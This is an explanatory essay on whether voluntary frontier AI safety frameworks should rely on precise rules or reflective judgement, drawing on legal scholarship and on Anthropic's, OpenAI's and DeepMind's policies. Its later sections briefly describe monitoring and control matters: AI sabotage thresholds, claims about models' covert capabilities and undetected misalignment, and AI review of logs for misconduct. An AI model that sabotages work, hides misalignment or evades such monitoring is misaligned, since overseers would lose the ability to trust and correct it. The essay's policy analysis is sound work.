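# Rules or judgement: how voluntary AI safety frameworks should be governed

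## What are these frameworks, and what would it mean to govern them by rules or by judgement?

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets out how it will test its own models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems, began writing these policies in 2023, though no law required them to. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

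*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies that aim to keep the dangers of frontier systems at an acceptable level. There is no universal standard for what is acceptable, so each developer sets its own level. The potential harms are very large. The rubric counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

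Much of the argument over these documents is about their form. Some people want precise rules that an outsider can check. Others think the science is too young for that, and would rather have a company deliberate over each model and explain its decision. The disagreement is hard to state clearly because "rules" and "judgement" each mean several things.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks start from a threat scenario in which a model could lead to mass harm, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree using it to build a biological weapon. The company uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it promises stronger protection. It then needs a way to test whether a model has reached that level. Developers run question sets and simulated tasks, hire experts to attack the model (red-teaming), or compare how novices do with and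 without its help. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's "early warning evaluations", which the company would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold.

Crossing the threshold triggers a safeguard. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them has the model. Others, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, limit what users can do with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this link between ability and response an if-then commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices make such weapons, then the developer will tighten its security and monitor use in real time. In stricter versions, the company also promises to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready.

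Someone has to read the test results and decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names the Safety Advisory Group, which may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees them. The remaining part is a procedure for amending the framework, which companies use more often than one might expect. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

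Not every framework has every part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks then in existence. All twelve have deployment safeguards, some arrangement for accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Four frameworks therefore have a procedure for changing the policy but no conditions for halting development.

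### How they spread

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic credits the centre with the idea and claims to have been the first major AI company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict precautions, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs described systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the levels it could foresee. It also promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, but dropped that promise in 2026.

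OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024 and called it exploratory. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to write frameworks.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the closest thing to a common template. Each signatory commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to say what it will do when a model reaches them, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy the model. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), is mostly praise for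 the agreement. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed it, but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

The signatories gave themselves until the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 twelve had a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published no such framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nobody penalised the companies that missed the deadline.

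### Four questions inside one

A debate about "rules versus judgement" can be about how precise a requirement is, whether its content is set before or after the event, who decides, or whether anyone can enforce it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Rules and judgement differ partly in how precise the requirements are. A codified rule fixes the content of a requirement in advance, so applying it takes little evaluation, while an open-ended standard leaves people to settle the content when they apply it. Anthropic's 2023 definition of an ASL-3 model contained one of each. A model qualified if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a listed set of tasks that test for autonomous replication, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Two evaluators with the same test results should agree on whether a model reached 50 per cent, but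 they could easily disagree on whether it increased the risk "substantially".

Companies have chosen different kinds of thresholds. In the passages METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is immature. xAI prefers numerical thresholds, but it describes them as ones it "may utilize", and a threshold doesn't bind a company that is free not to use it.

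A requirement's timing and its precision are different things, though people confuse them because they usually go together. In 2023 Anthropic left the tests for ASL-4 blank and promised to write them before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so the requirement had no content when it was published but was to be given definite content before anyone had to apply it. Courts sometimes set a precise requirement only after the event. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for two barges that sank in a gale, because the tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up the storm warnings. No statute required receivers and few tug lines supplied them, so the owner learned of the requirement only after the barges had sunk.

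The wording of a threshold may not specify who decides. NVIDIA scores its models from one to five for risk. A model scored four needs approval from a business unit leader, and a model scored five needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. A company can also change who decides without changing the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

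A commitment is enforceable if someone other than the company's own management can detect a breach and penalise it. A regulator that can issue fines is little use if it cannot see the test results, and a well-informed critic with no powers can only embarrass the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether developers comply, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

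These issues are easy to confuse. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades the companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index says that their frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. These criticisms concern precision, enforcement and who decides, and a company could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

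Precision and enforceability are the pair that people run together most often, so it is worth crossing them.

| | No outsider can enforce it | An outsider can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Anthropic's 2023 commitment to test its models at three-month intervals | The EU's data protection law: report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours |
| **Open-ended** | OpenAI's promise, quoted by METR, to deploy highly capable models only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | The duty of reasonable care in the law of negligence |

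The three-month interval is a very precise requirement. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had allowed better tests and posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. All of this may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the same company wrote the rule, identified the breach, excused it and changed the rule.

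The duty to take reasonable care is very vague, yet courts have long awarded damages for breaching it. Defendants cannot look up in advance exactly what the duty requires, but they also cannot escape it by deciding that their own conduct was fine. The duty is enforceable because an injured party can sue and a judge independent of the defendant decides the case.

So a company that answers its critics by replacing "sufficiently minimized" with a number has moved its promise up the table and not across it. To move across, somebody outside has to acquire the means to check and to punish. (California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, is an attempt at this.)

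The rows of the table are the ends of a scale. Even the 72-hour deadline has an exception for breaches unlikely to put people at risk, and someone has to judge what is unlikely. Companies can also keep promises that nobody can enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match everything the participants in its public bug bounty could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. The measure of success was a report by Anthropic, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust, but the company did the work without anyone having to threaten it.

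### What reflective judgement is

The open-ended row ranges from careful deliberation to doing as one pleases. People who defend governing frameworks by judgement mean something at the careful end, reflective judgement. This is deciding each case by weighing the reasons and comparing it with earlier cases, with the guiding principles themselves open to revision. It has two roots in philosophy.

One is casuistry, reasoning from settled cases to new ones. Catholic moral theologians practised it widely in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Blaise Pascal damaged its reputation in the 1650s by accusing Jesuit confessors of using it to excuse almost anything. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a US commission on medical research whose members often agreed about which experiments were acceptable but disagreed about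 which principles made them acceptable.

A casuist starts with a settled case. Suppose everyone agrees that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen must not be released until strong filters are in place. Now suppose a new model is useless to novices but saves a trained virologist months of work. The casuist asks what made the first case clear. The new model is less worrying if the reason was the number of people who would gain a dangerous ability, but it may be worse if the reason was the severity of what any one of them could do.

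The other root is reflective equilibrium, the adjustment of principles and verdicts to each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in 1955, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose a company holds that a model is dangerous only if it reveals information that search engines and textbooks do not. Its evaluators then test a model that reveals nothing new but corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory, and they are convinced it is dangerous. They can either give up that verdict or widen the principle to cover coaching as well as information. Neither the principle nor the verdict automatically takes priority, so they keep whichever they have better reason to keep.

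Discretion is much less demanding than judgement. Someone with discretion may decide either way and owes nobody an explanation. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances it deems appropriate. This is discretion, because the clause doesn't require the company to give reasons or to treat similar cases alike.

The company's behaviour later that year came closer to reflective judgement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and published his reasons. He wrote that the company had raised the standard of safety and security it required before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can judge the company's next decision against reasons of this kind. To exercise reflective judgement fully,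 the company would also have to compare the decision with its earlier ones, explain why previous models did not warrant a similar wait, and accept that the same considerations will count next time.

The Seoul commitments already contain some of these ingredients. Signatories are to explain how they arrived at their thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and publish their reasons when they change approach. A casuist would ask for such examples. But the commitments also call for thresholds clear enough to assess whether a model has breached them, so they were evidently not meant to force a choice between rules and judgement.

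This definition allows principles to be revised, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company revised them because it learned something or because they had become inconvenient. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This could be a proper use of reflective equilibrium, but readers can tell only if the company shows which cases the old wording got wrong.

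Some insiders doubt that any of this goes deep enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, argued for looking past specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi agrees about culture but also wants rules and laws, while thinking that determined people can game any rule. They can presumably game a duty to give reasons too, since clever staff can justify most decisions.

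Even so, reflective judgement can be enforceable. US courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" when the agency has not adequately explained it. The judge must be able to read the agency's reasons and make it redo the work, but she need not know what the right decision was.

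## When does a precise rule work better than an open-ended standard?

Legislators and government agencies had to choose between precise rules and open-ended standards long before AI companies did, and lawyers and economists have written a lot about how to choose. They mostly compare the burdens each places on everyone affected, including mistakes and paperwork.

### Deciding before or after

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gave the comparison its usual form. It separates rules from standards only by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a court settles a standard's content afterwards. Either way, somebody has to work out the right requirement. A legislature can pay for research on a chemical and then ban people from dumping it, or it can ban the dumping of "hazardous" waste and let a judge hear the experts when somebody dumps the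 chemical. The research is much the same, but the legislature pays for it once under a rule, while under a standard someone may have to pay for it again in each new case.

A precise rule works better when the same question comes up often. If a chemical comes up in court every week, studying it once in advance and setting a rule avoids the waste of hearing experts each time. Advance study is probably wasteful for a chemical that comes up once in thirty years, because it would also mean studying hundreds of others that are never dumped.

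Let R be the cost of writing the rule and r the cost of applying it once, and let S and s be the same costs for the standard. After n cases the rule has cost R + rn and the standard S + sn. Normally R is larger than S, and s is larger than r, so the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In words, the rule pays once the number of cases exceeds the difference in writing cost divided by the saving per case.

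The cost of applying a law includes what people spend to find out what it requires. Drivers can read a speed limit off a sign, but if the law requires only a "reasonable speed", they have to guess what a court would accept. Some people won't pay for legal advice and will guess wrong, which is another disadvantage of a standard.

Only similar cases count towards n. Courts hear an enormous number of negligence claims, but the accidents differ so much that a detailed rule for any particular kind would rarely apply, and legislatures have mostly left the law of negligence open-ended.

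Precedent complicates the comparison because it can turn a standard into a rule. After *The T.J. Hooper*, any tug owner knew to carry a working radio, and later cases cost much less to litigate than the first. A standard becomes a rule in this way only if later judges follow the first decision.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how precise the law is, so a rule can also be sophisticated. People who complain that rules are blunt are often comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard, when the lawmaker could have written a sophisticated rule.

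### An illustration

For example, suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 5 per case to apply, while a standard costs 20 to write and 15 per case to apply. The rule costs 80 more to write but saves 10 per case, so the two break even at 8 cases.

If the field changes so fast that the rule is out of date after 6 cases, the rule will have cost 130 by then and the standard 110, so the standard is the better choice.

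The example so far assumes that whoever applies the standard is trying to get the answer right. Suppose instead that the decision-maker has a stake in the answer, and that the resulting bad decisions cost 10 per case. Over 6 cases, the standard now costs 170, compared with 130 for the rule. With these numbers, any bias that costs more than about 3.3 per case makes the rule cheaper.

However, this calculation counts bias only against the standard, which is fair only if the rule's author had no stake in the outcome. A company that writes its own rule can set the threshold so high that no model it expects to build will reach it. If a lax rule also does 10 of harm per case, its total over 6 cases is 190, and the standard's total is again lower.

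| Invented example | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases | 140 | 140 |
| 6 cases, then the rule is out of date | 130 | 110 |
| 6 cases, and an interested party applies the standard | 130 | 170 |
| 6 cases, and the interested party also wrote the rule | 190 | 170 |

Under these conditions, a rule's benefit therefore depends on who wrote it and whether they knew when writing it which outcome would suit them.

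### Rules that cover too much or too little

Even a well-written rule sometimes gives the wrong result because every rule rests on a generalisation, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant owner who has had trouble with dogs might ban them to stop animals from bothering her customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid guide dog, and it is also under-inclusive because it lets in a pet monkey.

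The owner could tell her waiters to ignore the sign whenever that would serve its purpose, but then they would be applying the purpose directly, and she might as well take the sign down. On Schauer's account, a rule only has force if people follow it in some cases where it fails to serve its purpose. Rules are largely a way of allocating power, and this one leaves the decision with the owner rather than her waiters. Schauer accepts that following the rule gives up some of the best decisions, but it protects her from the worst decisions of waiters whose judgement she doesn't trust.

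Anthropic's old threshold of 50 per cent on a set of autonomous replication tasks has the same problem. A model might pass the tasks but be very bad at replicating itself on real computers, or it might fail them because the evaluators prompted it badly. But if Anthropic may disregard the score whenever it thinks the result is misleading, the threshold does little to constrain the company.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, divides precision into qualities that can conflict. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University, illustrated the conflict with airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the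 cost of replacing them. It could write the requirement in several ways:

- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. Everyone understands this, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This looks faithful to the aim, but people will disagree about what it means.
- No one may fly who falls within a set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. This is objective and perhaps accurate, but it is laborious to use.

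Adding exceptions to an age limit for pilots doesn't solve the problem. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" tests the wrong thing. The US aviation regulator chose a fixed limit of sixty in 1959, and Congress raised it to sixty-five in 2007.

Many administrative lawyers at the time wanted more precision. ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on their procedures, had spent the 1970s urging the securities regulator, the immigration service and the parole commission, among others, to put their policies into rules. Diver's article grew partly out of a report for ACUS, but he concluded that the right amount of precision varies from rule to rule and was wary of generalising further.

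He did say which considerations tend to matter most in different situations. If people can easily conceal a harmful act, such as the unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals, clear wording matters most because it makes violations easier to prove. If officials have to settle a great many disputes, they need clear-cut rules to get through them. But where putting a case in the wrong category has very serious consequences, lawmakers should prefer either a flexible rule or a very intricate one. And when many people with different values have to agree on a text, they tend to choose vague words because that leaves them less to agree on. This may explain why two governments and a group of competing companies settled on "deemed intolerable" at Seoul.

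### When more rules make the law less certain

Kaplow, Schauer and Diver all take it that a precise rule at least tells people where they stand. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who has studied regulators for decades, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules give more certainty than principles only when the activity is simple and stable and no huge economic interests are involved. When the activity is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, he argues, principles give more certainty.

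His main example is tax. A legislature writes a precise rule, and a well-paid adviser finds a transaction that complies with its wording but defeats its purpose. The legislature adds another rule to close the gap, but the two rules don't quite fit together, so the adviser can exploit the mismatch as well. After some decades, the code is enormous, and although each provision is fairly clear on its own, nobody can say with confidence whether a given scheme is legal.

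Braithwaite's *Making tax law more certain* (2003) proposes that the legislature first make a few overarching principles binding, including one against tax avoidance. It would then write rules for the complex areas and provide that the principle overrides the rule if they conflict. It would also write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions, each with an explanation of how it follows from the principles. These sets are worked examples, so a taxpayer who complies with one but violates the principle would still owe the tax. Braithwaite expected some judges to revert to putting rules first, so he wanted judges, practitioners and the public to keep discussing the principles until they understood them in roughly the same way.

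*The coherent principles approach to tax law design* (Pinder, 2005) describes how the Australian government phased in principle-based drafting of tax law, starting with some new measures and with amendments that did not require extensive rewriting. Pinder argues that the resulting law can be both more certain and less complex. But his article explains a programme that the Treasury was promoting, so it is better evidence of what the drafters hoped for than of what taxpayers experienced.

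Nursing homes provide a more direct test. In *Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared how countries inspect them. Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, on matters such as privacy and a homelike environment, while American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements. The Australians' ratings were more consistent. No inspector can keep 500 requirements in mind, so each notices a different selection of them, whereas inspectors with 31 standards can discuss every one and agree on a rating. This counts against the idea that precise provisions together make a predictable system, though no AI framework has anywhere near 500 requirements.

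Braithwaite's conditions for preferring principles fit frontier AI well, because the field is complex, changes fast and involves vast sums of money. However, his tax design depends on an independent judge, who can use the binding principle against a taxpayer who has obeyed the letter of a rule. If a company interprets its own framework, it can use the same principle to excuse itself from a threshold it finds inconvenient.

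### What principles depend on

In 2007 the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks and markets, was moving to what it called a more principles-based approach, and American politicians were praising it as a model. A year later the British bank Northern Rock had failed and the approach had fallen out of favour. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008) examines what such a system needs. Supporters called the approach flexible and critics called it lax. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thought both could be right about different parts of the same system.

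The label "principles-based" caused confusion partly because it covered different things. A regulator can have principles in its rulebook and still supervise by checklist, or have detailed rules and supervise by principles. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but its regulator adopted the approach anyway. The FSA's principles did not replace its rules, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Black wanted detailed rules to supplement the principles in some areas, and principles to catch people who exploit gaps in the rules.

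She identified seven paradoxes in regulating by principles. A principle can make a regulator's aim clearer to managers but leave their lawyers less sure what it requires. It conveys its purpose better than a detailed rule, yet it can also hinder communication. Firms gain freedom in how they comply, but they may be cautious if they can't tell what the enforcers will accept. Regulators gain freedom too, and may become just as cautious when politicians won't support tough action. Principles give a firm's compliance department more to do, which helps a strong department and overwhelms a weak one. They can encourage an ethical culture, but they also require firms to treat compliance as a risk to be managed, which can stifle that culture. Finally, principles can build trust between a regulator and its firms, but they work poorly, if at all, unless much of that trust already exists.

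The compliance paradox is the most relevant to AI companies. Vague requirements can make firms more careful, and in some experiments financial officers reported less aggressively under an imprecise accounting standard than under a precise one. But a bank errs on the side of caution because the FSA might punish it. A company with a voluntary framework has no enforcer whose reaction it must guess, so vagueness gives it much less reason to be careful.

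*The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that the financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but detailed rules did not fare much better. The crisis is therefore poor evidence for either approach.

### Which way AI development pushes

Precise rules work better for decisions that a company makes often and that resemble each other, such as who may access its model weights or whether a user's request gets past a filter. A frontier company releases only a handful of major models a year, and each one differs from the last, so a detailed rule about release would get little use and a standard is more suitable.

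Whether a rule works better also depends on how many companies share it. In the invented example, if three companies each write their own rule and apply it 6 times, they spend 390 in total, compared with 330 if each writes its own standard. If one body writes a single text for all three, the rule costs 190 and the standard 290. Voluntary frameworks give up most of this saving because each company writes its own.

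Rapid change also favours standards. The nine versions of Anthropic's policy have lasted about four months on average, although not every revision changed the thresholds. Diver worried about outdated rules because agencies find them slow and expensive to amend. Outdated rules are much less of a problem for a company, which can amend its framework whenever its management and board agree. But this also means the company is bound by a rule only for as long as it wants to be.

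Very high stakes can favour either a rule or a standard. If one bad release could kill thousands of people, the cost of drafting matters little compared with which form lets through fewer dangerous models. Diver's advice about serious misclassification favours flexibility. But releasing a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, which is worse than losing some months of revenue by holding back a safe one. This favours a rule that deliberately covers too much, such as a low threshold that some harmless models will cross. Such a rule helps only with dangers its drafters knew to test for. A general duty to look for new dangers might catch others.

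The case for precise rules is stronger when a company judges the safety of its own models. The company earns revenue from releasing a model, and psychologists have good evidence that people with a stake in a decision lean towards the answer that suits them. It also knows more than any outsider about what its safeguards cost and how well they work, and a vague requirement gives it more room to use that knowledge in its own favour.

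A company might reply with two arguments from Diver's work. He found that officials can reasonably use vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting acts, because a licence depends on a complicated prediction, as a release decision does. He also thought that an agency's instructions to its own staff need less precision than its rules for the public, because the staff share a training and are closely supervised. A safety framework is partly an instruction to staff. But both arguments concern officials who have no stake in the outcome, while a company deciding whether to release its own model does have one.

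### Starting with principles and moving to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to the regulation of frontier AI. It treats rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is close to the principle end, and a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities with a specified protocol is close to the rule end. For each requirement, policymakers have to choose a point on the spectrum and decide who should make the requirement more specific.

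"From Principles to Rules" recommends that governments start by making high-level principles mandatory, while writing rules where they already can. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more like rules.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their recommendation. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.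 They accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might want more rules from the start.

Most of the assumptions imply that a rule would be hard to write or would soon be out of date. The assumption about incentives corresponds to the bias term in the formula, which the proposal addresses through close oversight. Defenders of voluntary frameworks tend to borrow only part of this argument. Schuett and colleagues would agree with Microsoft that the science is immature, but their principles are legally binding and come with an overseer. Without an overseer, the assumption about incentives becomes a reason to want precise rules now.

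The proposal's claim that regulators can assess what they could not have written is weaker. People often can do this, as when a reader spots a bad proof without being able to find a good one, but that reader can see the whole proof. The proposal assumes that regulators have limited access to information. Until they have more, a company could satisfy an inexperienced regulator with a well-written document.

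Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum later made a similar argument in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They would require companies to write and follow their own risk plans under human oversight.

Legislators have also combined broad duties with a few precise ones, though not necessarily because of this proposal, since the EU passed its AI Act before the chapter came out. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is a precise rule but a rough proxy for danger. Developers of such models must then "assess and mitigate" the risks, which is an open-ended standard, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 turned the last phrase into deadlines of between two and fifteen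 days, depending on the harm. The code also requires each developer to define and justify its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly gives companies fifteen days to report a critical safety incident but lets them choose their own capability thresholds.

The move to rules has begun with reporting deadlines. Kaplow's theory would predict this, since the same deadline suits every company and doesn't go out of date when the models improve. Release decisions are fewer and harder to compare, and the law still leaves each company to write and apply its own test for them.

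## How much do the frameworks now in force leave to judgement?

The law leaves each company to write its own test for releasing a model, so what a company has to show depends mostly on its own framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but in late October it was still applying the April 2025 version. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025, and xAI published its own in August 2025. Anthropic's framework has changed the most and needs the most explanation.

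### Anthropic's two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans for itself, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It introduced this split in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development.

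Both sets apply at four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known kinds and the other novel kinds. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up.

A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, along with access controls, a bug bounty and security measures. For the industry, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the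 model or by stealing its weights. It suggests what such an argument would probably need but prescribes no test. An engineer with access could check Anthropic's promise by attacking the old and new filters, but she would have to decide what makes an argument strong before she could check whether a developer had followed the recommendation.

The two sets differ most on automated research. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that a company's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for misconduct, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and test its filters better than its bug bounty does. It has mostly promised actions, which are easier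 to check and to achieve than the result the recommendation describes.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap adds goals with dates, such as the filter-testing goal that Anthropic completed in October. Anthropic judged whether it had met that goal by comparing an automated system for finding weaknesses with the bug bounties it ran between April and September. The company describes Roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. It may change them, although it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not reach it. Some of Anthropic's most precise statements are therefore goals that it has promised only to try to meet.

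### Risk Reports and who reads them

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Anthropic must describe its tests and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits to the world justify that risk.

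The company's experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

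Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what this reasoning looks like in practice. Its section on misalignment builds an argument from eight claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and a later claim is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Critics can attack each claim separately, which is much better than a bare assurance. But the policy sets no probability at which "unlikely" becomes good enough. (The section also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which can hardly count for much when the question is whether Claude is trustworthy.)

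Anthropic must commission an external review when two conditions hold. First, the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. Second, the public version leaves out so much that readers could not tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the second condition is met. The reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment on its reasoning and the redactions. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

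The Trust can also ask for a review of all or part of the report when neither condition holds. It has a say over who the reviewers are, and version 3.2 gave it a right to regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. These powers help the Trust find out what is going on, but they don't let it stop a release. It also can't block changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose and the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

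METR has already reviewed parts of the August report, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The policy gives formal reviewers more freedom, barring them only from disclosing confidential information.

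METR saw far more for a later project, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers could not retrace its reasoning.

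### A numerical threshold that still needs judgement

The automated-research threshold is the most quantitative of Anthropic's four. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that each year developers normally triple both the computing power they use and their efficiency in using it, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year.

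Applying this threshold takes judgement, even though it looks like a codified rule. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further if it continues.

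In its August report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed. People who broadly agreed about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed a numerical threshold.

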